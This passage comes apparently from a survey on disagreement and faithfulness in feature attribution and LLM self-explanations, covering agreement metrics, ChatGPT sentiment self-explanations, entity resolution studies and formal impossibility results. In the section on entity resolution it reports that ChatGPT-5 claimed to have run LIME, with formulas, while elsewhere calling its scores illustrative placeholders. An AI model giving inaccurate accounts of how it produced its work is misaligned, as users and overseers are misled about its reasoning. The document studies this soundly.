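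Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses. This is not an estimate of how often users would see disagreement in ordinary work, because the researchers picked the examples. The paper is also inconsistent about how they picked them. In the main text, they report choosing examples with high disagreement, but in an appendix they report choosing examples with the highest rank correlation.

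Participants who saw a disagreement chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the options, and gradient times input 7% of the time. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". The researchers sorted the reasons for choosing a method into three main groups:

- A third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, including its theory and how recently its paper came out.
- Another 32% were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition.
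- In 23%, the participant said that LIME or SHAP suits data in tables.

None of these reasons is based on evidence of how the network made its prediction about the defendant. A method with good theory can still answer a different question from the user's, and matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, not necessarily faithful. One participant preferred Kernel SHAP because it fitted a guess about which features were relevant, but added that the guess might be wrong. Another noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. If that explanation was faithful, discarding it as implausible would have hidden this possible sign of bias.

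A few of the "it depends" answers had better reasons behind them. One participant would choose based on whether they wanted to know how the defendant compared with some baseline person or how the prediction responded to small changes. This is close to the check that Sarpong and Commey recommend.

The researchers also asked how participants handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 19 who had used explanations and answered the question, 14 had come across disagreements. Seven of those relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software. Five had no way of deciding, and two used or proposed a faithfulness metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or are unsure what to do, combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people. It supports the claim that some specialists have no sound procedure, but the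 sample is too small to estimate how common that is.

Krishna and colleagues advise deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. They measured only agreement, so their experiment cannot show which of the six methods is best for a given purpose. They left the causes of disagreement to later research, which has traced part of the disagreement to differences in how each method approximates the model around an input.

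### Transformers and the choice of measure

By the time of the study, transformers such as BERT and DistilBERT, which are built from layers of attention, had largely replaced LSTMs for text. On DistilBERT, whether two explanation methods count as agreeing can depend on the correlation measure. Jukić and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP on four datasets and found a tau between 0.29 and 0.42 and a Pearson's r between 0.54 and 0.71. Krishna and colleagues proposed 0.50 as the line between agreement and disagreement for Spearman's rho. If the same threshold is applied to tau and r, the two methods disagree on all four datasets by tau and agree on all four by r.

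Agreement between methods also depended on the network, as it had for Neely and colleagues. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings on Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM, with a tau of 1.00 on all four datasets, but on DistilBERT their tau was only between 0.16 and 0.28.

Jukić and colleagues also found that agreement depended on how easily the model had learned an example. They compared easy examples, which the model classified correctly after every one of five passes through the training data, with ambiguous ones, which it got right only two or three times. On all four datasets, the methods agreed less on the easy examples, even though the model is confident about them. For the film-review sentences, average r was 0.24 on the easy examples and 0.36 on the ambiguous ones.

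Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy example often contains several pieces of evidence, any of which would be enough. If a review has "superb", "brilliant" and "moving" in it, small changes to one word hardly affect the score, so gradient-based methods have little to measure. This resembles the flat part of the curve in Sundararajan and colleagues' example, where the gradient was zero for an input that mattered. Jukić and colleagues' explanation is a hypothesis, but they did find that the model's internal representation of an input was less sensitive to small changes where its confidence was high. They also tested changes in training that raise agreement between the methods.

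### How many words to compare

The value of $k$ can change the result even with the same measure. For the rankings a, b, c, d, e and b, c, a, e, d, feature agreement is 0 at $k = 1$, 0.50 at $k = 2$, 1 at $k = 3$, 0.75 at $k = 4$ and 1 again at $k = 5$. For a fixed $k$, the minimum overlap also depends on the length of the text. With $k = 11$, two lists from a 15-word sentence must share at least seven words, while two lists from a 44-word sentence need not share any.

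Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) studied this effect on DistilBERT in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the same examples, people had marked the words they considered important, on average about four out of 21.

Their measure, agreement@k, is the share of methods that include a word in their top $k$, averaged over all words that at least one method included. If two methods choose "superb, moving, plot" and "superb, moving, film", the shares are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement@k is 0.75, while feature agreement is 0.67. If the two methods have no words in common, every share is 0.5, so agreement@k is 0.5, while feature agreement is 0.

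Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, particularly when $k$ was small. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient times input was in the group with the lowest agreement, though agreement within these pairs rose as $k$ grew. Krishna and colleagues had instead found the highest agreement among gradient methods on the LSTM. The two studies differ in model, task, measure and $k$, so we can't tell from them which difference reversed the order.

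Kamp and colleagues proposed letting each explanation determine its own $k$. Their rule reads the importance numbers from left to right through the sentence and keeps a word if its number is higher than both neighbours' and above the sentence average. Suppose a method gives these numbers:

| The | plot | is | truly | superb | and | moving | throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

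The average is about 0.20. The rule keeps "superb" and "moving". It drops "plot", which scores higher than its neighbours but below the average, and "truly", which scores above the average but lower than a neighbour. A fixed $k$ of 3 would have included "truly". Kamp and colleagues regard "truly" and "superb" as part of the same signal, so if a second method put its weight on a different word of the same phrase, the disagreement might not be important.

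The rule selected an average of 4.5 words for the version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. It raised the agreement score of gradient times input by 0.10 compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, which is roughly what people chose. For integrated gradients, the gain over a fixed $k$ of 4 was 0.01. The rule gave no gain over fixed values of $k$ above 5. Some of the improvement over small values of $k$ may come from longer lists, which overlap more by chance. The rule is most useful for tasks where nobody has marked the important words and a researcher would otherwise have to guess $k$.

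*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) builds on this rule and gives the same warning about long lists. Keeping every word with an above-average score would add groups of redundant neighbours to the list and inflate agreement. The paper also notes that earlier rules like this did not explicitly account for negative scores. In a review that the model classed as positive, the word "slow" with a strongly negative score would rarely be a peak, so Kamp and colleagues' rule would usually leave it out. Krishna and colleagues rank words by the size of their scores regardless of sign, so they might put it near the top.

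### Explanations of news summaries

A classifier gives one score for a whole text, but a summarisation model produces a sequence of words, each of which needs its own attribution. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) applied LIME, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and attention to BART (2019) and PEGASUS (2020), two transformers trained to summarise news, using 500 articles for each model. They combined the word scores into one score per article sentence and compared the methods using four of Krishna and colleagues' measures.

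The methods disagreed substantially in how they ranked sentences, even though using whole sentences removes disagreements over neighbouring words. Using larger units therefore does not guarantee the kind of agreement that LIME and Kernel SHAP showed on regions of photographs.

Aswani and Shetty tried to reduce the disagreement by dividing each article into groups of sentences with similar meaning. The model summarized each group separately, and the four methods explained each summary. Agreement rose significantly, but this is weak evidence that the methods had become more consistent, because some of the measures rise automatically when texts are shorter. With $k = 3$, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of 0.15 on an article of 20 sentences and 0.60 on a group of five. Rank correlation doesn't have this bias, since its average for random rankings is zero at any length.

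Dividing the article also changes what the methods explain. The summary of one group of sentences is a different output from the summary of the whole article, and the model produces it without the rest of the article as input. The methods could agree about every short summary and still disagree about why the model produced the summary of the whole article.

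## ChatGPT's explanations of its own sentiment judgements

Conversational language models can explain their own answers in what researchers call self-explanations. When a user asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive, it said the review appeared to be, and cited phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate". ChatGPT gives the explanation with its answer, so no gradients or hundreds of extra runs are needed. But it generates the explanation word by word, like any other text, and a reason that sounds plausible may have played no part in the answer.

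Huang and colleagues tested how faithful these explanations are. They asked ChatGPT to give its explanations as attributions so that they could score them alongside those from occlusion and LIME.

### One number for every word

The researchers drew 100 sentences, averaging 18.2 words, at random from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection of film reviews from which SST-2 is derived. They prompted ChatGPT to label each sentence positive or negative, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and give every word and punctuation mark an importance score from −1 to 1. They asked for the importance scores before the label in one version of the prompt and after it in another.

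Huang and colleagues could not see the probabilities that ChatGPT assigned to its possible next words, so they used its stated confidence as the model score, both for the faithfulness metrics and for computing occlusion and LIME. Each LIME explanation needed an average of 183 shortened versions of the sentence and took about 20 minutes.

Asking for an explanation also changed ChatGPT's answers. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked for no explanation, 88% when the explanation came after the label and 85% when it came before. The researchers therefore treated each prompt as creating a different model, and computed occlusion and LIME using the same prompt that produced the self-explanation. The scores of the three methods can be compared only within a prompt.

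The explanations depended on the prompt too. One review praised a film as "this wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT gave "conflicted" an importance of −0.5 when it explained before giving its label and 0.8 when it explained afterwards. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the difference, because they request the importance of each word but also define −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive sentiment. A score of −0.5 makes sense as a rating of the word's tone, while 0.8 makes more sense as a measure of its influence on the label.

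### Similar scores and different rankings

Huang and colleagues scored the explanations on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics. "Top-word flips" is the share of sentences whose label changes when the highest-ranked word is removed. "Removal needed" is the share of words that must be removed, in ranked order, before the label changes. "Deletion correlation" is the rank correlation between the words' importance scores and the effect of deleting each word on its own.

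| Prompt and explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Top-word flips (higher is better) | Removal needed (lower is better) | Deletion correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first: occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Explanation first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Explanation first: self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
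| Prediction first: occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Prediction first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Prediction first: self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method scores best on every metric. When the prediction comes first, LIME and the self-explanation tie on comprehensiveness and are 0.02 apart on sufficiency. Occlusion has the most top-word flips under both prompts, but that metric favours it by construction. The sample is also only 100 sentences, so top-word flip rates of 0.14 and 0.07 represent 14 sentences and 7, and the table has no margins of error.

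The table also has no row for a random ranking, unlike DeYoung and colleagues' table. Without that row, we can't tell whether ChatGPT's explanations and LIME's are equally good or equally uninformative.

Huang and colleagues suggest that self-explanations could replace LIME and take less computation, since they score about as well. That is doubtful for readers who look only at the top words. When the researchers counted only the highest-ranked words, about a fifth of each sentence, and ChatGPT predicted before explaining, LIME scored better on comprehensiveness (0.18 against 0.11). With a more natural prompt that simply asked for the most important words, ChatGPT's lists also scored 0.11 on comprehensiveness but did slightly better than LIME on sufficiency (0.25 against 0.26, where lower is better).

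The three methods also ranked the words differently. Huang and colleagues compared the rankings using Krishna and colleagues' agreement measures and found strong disagreement between every pair. They contrast this with older classifiers, whose explanations disagreed and also had very different faithfulness scores. They credit both findings to Krishna and colleagues, who measured only agreement. The large gaps in faithfulness come from a separate study by Zhou and Shah, which Huang and colleagues cite in the same passage.

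### Words whose removal changed nothing

Huang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the similar scores. The metrics may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one, or all three explanations may be mediocre and a much better, untried one may exist.

A lot of evidence supports the first reading. Removing a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words when it gave its explanation first, and for 54.5% when it gave its prediction first. In a sentence of average length, only about three words in the first case and eight in the second changed the confidence when removed alone.

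Removing several words often made no difference either. The researchers took "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", which ChatGPT rated 0.90, and removed one item at a time. Removing "ever" changed nothing, and removing "greatest" lowered the score to 0.80. The score was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained, which expresses no opinion. Removing "One" then lowered it to 0.50, where it stayed until only a comma was left. Only two of the nine removals changed the score, and removing "One" lowered it three times as much as removing "greatest".

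Rounding is a likely cause of the zero scores from occlusion. ChatGPT stated its confidence in a few round values, such as 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. If removing a word would have lowered an exact probability from 0.91 to 0.88, ChatGPT might have written 0.9 both times, and occlusion would have given the word a zero. Huang and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT fills in missing words as a person would, treating the gaps as minor typing errors. Removing the top word changed ChatGPT's label between 7% and 18% of the time, compared with about 25% in an earlier experiment by Zhou and Shah on RoBERTa, a classifier related to BERT.

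The importance numbers were also coarse. When ChatGPT gave its explanation first, it used an average of only 2.72 different values per sentence, so most words were tied, and the researchers ordered tied words at random. They tried to get finer numbers by putting worked examples in the prompt, but ChatGPT copied values from the examples. After seeing an example in which "great" had an importance of 0.825, it gave the word the same value in a new sentence.

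The clearest sign of trouble is in the deletion correlations, where occlusion scored 0.00 and −0.02. It should score 1, because its importance numbers are the effects of deleting each word. Huang and colleagues blame the random ordering of tied words, but ties alone should not have lowered the correlations that far. Suppose deleting each of three words in an 18-word sentence lowers ChatGPT's score by a different amount, and deleting any of the other 15 has no effect. Even if both rankings put those 15 in a random order, Spearman's rho would average about 0.42. Something else probably went wrong with this metric, so its figures are not evidence about any of the three explanations.

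Two explanations that agree perfectly on the three important words but order the other 15 at random would have an average rho of 0.42, below Krishna and colleagues' threshold of 0.50. Part of the disagreement over ChatGPT may therefore come from arbitrary orderings of words that had the same score.

The model score has another problem. The researchers asked ChatGPT for its confidence in the label it chose, and it labelled one review negative with a confidence of 0.7. But in the comparison of top words, the formula for a changed label treats every score above 0.5 as one label and every other score as the opposite one. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled confident negative answers.

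The second reading is harder to test. An 18-word sentence has 816 possible sets of three words, so a researcher could try them all to see whether any scores far better than LIME's choice. Huang and colleagues did not do this. Even if one set did score far better, the reason might be an oddity like the word "One". We would need a more reliable metric to say that a better explanation had been missed.

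### Finer scores and newer models

Newer models still round their stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, used at most 12 different confidence values on any of four datasets, and only 8 on SST-2. Averaging over the digits the model might have written in the same answer, weighted by their probabilities, produced at least 630 different values on each dataset.

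*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the probabilities that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B assigned to different confidence numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability among the most likely numbers. On a scale from 0 to 20, the share was between 67% and 70%. The paper attributes the rounding to how often round numbers appear in training text, while Huang and colleagues attributed it to later training on human feedback. Either way, stated confidence is a poor model score for measuring the effect of a single word.

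Faithfulness tests can separate methods better when they use the model's probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five explanation methods on 100 examples, the same number as in the ChatGPT experiment, but used a small model whose probabilities were available. It measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is small in probability but large in log-odds, from 6.9 to 4.6. On pairs of sentences, LIME and two versions of SHAP had log-odds comprehensiveness between 4.7 and 4.9, compared with 4.1 for occlusion. LIME and both versions of SHAP also beat a random ranking.

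This supports the first reading, because a finer score separated LIME from occlusion and chance. But the three leading methods still had similar scores, and the experiment did not include self-explanations.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), since revised to cover newer models, compares self-explanations with gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Brandl and Eberle asked four open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, to classify film-review sentences and then pick out the words that supported the label. They masked those words step by step and recorded the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. The gap closed fastest for the self-explanations, especially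 over the first 5% to 10% of the text.

The comparison was uneven, however. The self-explanations were unordered sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle used the test itself to order them, searching for the words whose removal closed the gap most. When they masked the same words in random order, the effect was weaker. They did not reorder the attribution methods' words this way, and those methods often gave their highest scores to formatting markers outside the review. A fairer test would rank only the words of the review and order every method's words in the same way. The comparison with human-marked words is more convincing because those words were ordered by the same procedure as the self-explanations. In that comparison, the models' own choices were at least as faithful overall.

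An earlier experiment had favoured attributions. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, masked important words and counted how often the label changed. On two tasks, masking every word changed the label less than 2% of the time for Mistral and Llama 2. These models performed poorly and tended to give the same label whatever the input, so no explanation could score well. This is a second way for a metric to fail, but it does not explain the ChatGPT results, since ChatGPT got at least 85% of the sentences right in the main experiment.

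The test became more informative after Fayyaz and colleagues trained three open models on the tasks. Gradient times input beat the self-explanations in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 on pairs of sentences, masking the words that gradient times input ranked highest changed the label 46% of the time, compared with 22% for the self-explanation and 28% for random words. The self-explanations were at a disadvantage because models sometimes listed the wrong number of words or words that weren't in the text, which could leave fewer words to mask.

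In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested explanations without using confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words it needed to classify a text, then replaced those words with a marker for redacted text. In a new conversation, they asked the model to classify the redacted text and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They counted the explanation as unfaithful if the model could still classify the text. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful word lists for two of the four tasks, but not for film reviews.

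This test works with any model that answers questions, and rounding cannot affect it. But it gives only a pass or a fail, and a list of every word in the text could pass without showing which words mattered.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compare self-explanations with SHAP values for models that assess financial records. The second paper's comparison measures agreement, although the paper calls it a direct audit of faithfulness. Like the early tests of attention, it uses another method's ranking as the standard.

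### Matching records in 2026

The largest difference between self-explanations and other methods comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) gave ten datasets of such pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B, and asked each model for a decision and a score for every field or word.

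They compared these scores with two methods that change the records and observe the model's answers. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records into one record of the pair and counts how often each change reverses the decision.

To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the highest-ranked features from every pair, recorded the model's F1 score at each step, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation, because the F1 score fell sharply once the top features were removed. LEMON and CERTA consistently scored below 0.1, while the self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. Every difference between a self-explanation and one of these methods was statistically significant.

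Here a faithfulness metric did distinguish the methods. It used yes-or-no decisions pooled over whole datasets, so it did not depend on stated confidence. The task may also be easier to test, since a single model number can be enough to tell whether two cameras match, while film reviewers often express their opinion several times in one review.

The measured size of the gap may be unreliable. CERTA looks for features whose change reverses the decision, which is close to what the metric scores highly. F1 also measures correct answers, so removing a feature that had misled the model can raise F1 and count against a faithful explanation that identified it. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole result, because the models were right on most pairs in most datasets, and LEMON, which works differently from CERTA, also did better than the self-explanations.

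The finding does not directly contradict Brandl and Eberle. In their study, self-explanations did better than methods based on the network's internal calculations, while in the study by Teofili and colleagues they did worse than methods that test the model on altered inputs. The conflict with Fayyaz and colleagues is more direct, because both studies used gradient times input. They differed in tasks, models, training and the ordering of the self-explanations, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

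The prompt affected explanations in entity resolution, as it had for ChatGPT in 2023. Teofili and colleagues requested explanations using a plain prompt, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, then compared the resulting rankings of fields. Kendall's tau between prompts averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Rephrasing the request could therefore give a user a substantially different list of reasons.

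The researchers also asked each model how it had calculated its scores, collecting 20 answers from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but in several answers it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full method. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next. These answers are also self-explanations, so they can't establish how the models produced the scores. But ChatGPT-5's contradictions show that a precise description of a method is not evidence that the model used it.

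Teofili and colleagues found a use for self-explanations despite these results. They took the features that a model named most often across the three prompts and had CERTA or LEMON test only those. The combined method was nearly as faithful as the full search and needed much less computation. It treats the self-explanations as guesses and checks them against the model's behaviour.

### Whether removal tests suit self-explanations

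Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations for three reasons. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Tiny changes to a prompt, such as a missing comma, can alter its answer. The model may also answer from its training rather than the input, so it can still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed.

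Researchers can address some of these objections. Teofili and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and found that the results varied by less than 5%. A random ranking measures how much the score changes when any words are removed. The third objection is harder to answer, as ChatGPT's score of 0.80 for "One of the, movies" illustrates. But if a model's explanation lists "greatest" as the reason and the model gives the same answer without that word, the explanation may be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

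Their objections also apply to occlusion and LIME, which calculate importance by removing words. If a language model's responses to sentences with missing words are too erratic for testing an explanation, they are also too erratic for producing one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether self-explanations help people make decisions. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness tests are still needed, but one of their proposals would reduce that need. They suggest that a model could give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check that evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model arrived at it.

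## Two small models in which the disagreement can be calculated

Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so they could only suggest reasons why explanations that ranked the words so differently had similar faithfulness scores. Both models in this section are invented, and each fits on one line, so anyone can check the results by hand. In the first, four attribution methods disagree even though each is applied correctly. In the second, two exactly opposite rankings get the same faithfulness scores.

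### Four correct answers about one function

The first model takes three numbers and returns

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_1^2\,x_2 + 1.2\,\min(2x_3,\,1)$$

The first term is zero whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ is zero. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x_3$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1.2. We want to explain the output at (1, 1, 1), which is 2.2. The baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Question it answers |
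|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output change as this feature changes slightly, in proportion to its size? |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.2 | How much of the output comes through this feature as all three grow from zero together? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | How far does the output fall if this feature alone goes to zero? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | How much does this feature add when it arrives, averaged over every order of arrival? |

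At (1, 1, 1), the gradient is $2x_1x_2 = 2$ for the first feature and $x_1^2 = 1$ for the second. It is 0 for the third, which is on the flat part of its curve. Every input is 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same values.

Integrated gradients averages each gradient over the points $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$ from zero to the input. The first two gradients are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, which average 2/3 and 1/3. The third is 2.4 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages 1.2.

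Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero makes the whole first term zero, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two is added later contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

Gradient times input ranks $x_3$ last, and the other three methods rank it first. A test supports each ranking. Raising $x_3$ from 1 to 1.1 leaves the output at 2.2, while raising $x_1$ by the same amount increases it to 2.41. But setting $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 1.2, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 1. Each ranking is faithful to the effect of one kind of change, so neither has to be wrong, although Jukić and colleagues' argument would require at least one to be.

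The choice of baseline also affects whether the methods agree. If 0.5 instead of 0 stands for a missing value, $x_3$ has already reached its plateau at the baseline and contributes nothing. Occlusion then gives (0.75, 0.50, 0), integrated gradients about (0.58, 0.29, 0) and Shapley values about (0.56, 0.31, 0). Changing the baseline, without changing the model, makes all four methods rank the features in the same order.

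### Attributions as approximations of the model nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put this kind of disagreement into a general form. They showed that eight methods, including all four in the table, fit a simple formula $g$ to the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input, and $\ell$ is a penalty for any mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on the altered input. The formula $g$ is linear, and its coefficients are the attribution. The methods differ only in the penalty and in the altered inputs they consider, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood.

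The plain gradient uses tiny random shifts, and SmoothGrad uses larger ones. Gradient times input and integrated gradients shrink every input feature by the same factor, the first very slightly and the second all the way to zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off, but weight the resulting combinations differently. DeepLIFT does not fit the scheme, because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

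LIME's answer depends on the neighbourhood it uses. Suppose it fits a linear formula with a constant term to the first model, using all eight on-off combinations, and each missing feature multiplies a combination's weight by $w$. Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get $1/(1+w)$, while $x_3$ always gets 1.2. With equal weights ($w = 1$), $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get 0.5, the same as their Shapley values. With $w = 0.5$ they get 0.67, and as $w$ approaches zero the amount approaches 1, which is occlusion's answer. A user who adjusts the width of LIME's neighbourhood is therefore choosing among different answers, probably without knowing it.

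Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the permitted kind can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d$. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation is most wrong and use the straight line from the original input to that point as the new neighbourhood. In the first model, a linear formula with slopes 2, 1 and 0 is accurate close to (1, 1, 1), but at (1, 1, 0) it predicts 2.2 when the true output is 1.

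The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the model, but it is weaker than its name suggests. If the model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem implies nothing. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly can also lie among inputs that no user would care about. So the theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere, but one explanation might still be good enough for every change that a particular user has in mind.

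Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by checking that it returns a linear model's coefficients. With continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass this sanity check, while integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the input. For binary inputs, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, which suits text whose words are either kept or deleted. But the check assumes an answer to the question in dispute. In the example of the two investments, the gradient would pass and gradient times input would fail, whichever method the investor needed.

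Han and colleagues trained a neural network on real data to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each explanation method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering those features should hardly change the prediction. When the researchers replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A faithfulness test alters inputs within a particular neighbourhood, and methods that use the same neighbourhood score better. The network may have been close to linear, since plain linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well, so the results may mostly reflect the difference between methods that report coefficients and methods that report coefficients multiplied by feature values.

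### What complete and linear attributions reveal

For the first model, the integrated gradients and the Shapley values each add up to exactly the output, 2.2, while gradient times input adds up to 3 and occlusion to 3.2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with this property can do no better than random guessing on some common questions, though many users take the property as a reason to trust them.

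Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ always add up to the gap between the output and its average over the baseline inputs $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

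Suppose three models with one feature all return 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1. The first rises to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. The second rises steadily and keeps rising past the input. The third rises to 1.5 at 0.75 and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. A complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in all three cases, yet a small increase in the feature would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. The attribution alone therefore doesn't show which way to change the feature to raise or lower the output.

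Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about guessing. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as rising or falling, and applies some rule to the attribution. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right on the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, and any rule,

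$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any specified way inside that range and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to satisfy the second assumption. If the user knows the model is linear, the theorem no longer applies.

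Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or deleted has only two, so the theorem does not directly cover word deletion. A similar ambiguity still arises. Suppose one model gives a score of 1 only if "superb" and "moving" are both present, another adds 0.5 for each, and a third gives 1 if either is present. All three give 0 when neither word is present. For a text containing both words, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three models, but deleting "superb" lowers the score by 1 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third.

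Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so these methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 slightly altered copies of the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, as expected, since both questions concern small changes. No method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments did not include text.

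SHAP and integrated gradients can still be useful despite these results. Shapley values give exactly what a user needs to divide the rise from a baseline among the features, averaged over the orders in which features are added. The theorem applies when the user draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the task precisely and then answering it as directly as possible, if necessary by running the model many times. They report that with ten features and a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

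The theorem limits what a user can infer from one attribution, and it would hold even if every complete and linear method agreed. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread it when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which several models fit the data equally well but rank correlated features differently.

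One of two ways to learn more from an attribution is to know more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single prediction gives no information about a complex model unless the model's developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

The other option is to stop dividing credit between features that work together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) develops this approach by attributing predictions to groups of features. In the first model, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $x_1$ and $x_2$ a combined 1, and setting both to zero lowers the output by 1. If those two features are treated as one group, the three methods that use the zero baseline agree on 1 for the group and 1.2 for $x_3$, but someone still has to decide which features belong together.

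### Opposite rankings with equal scores

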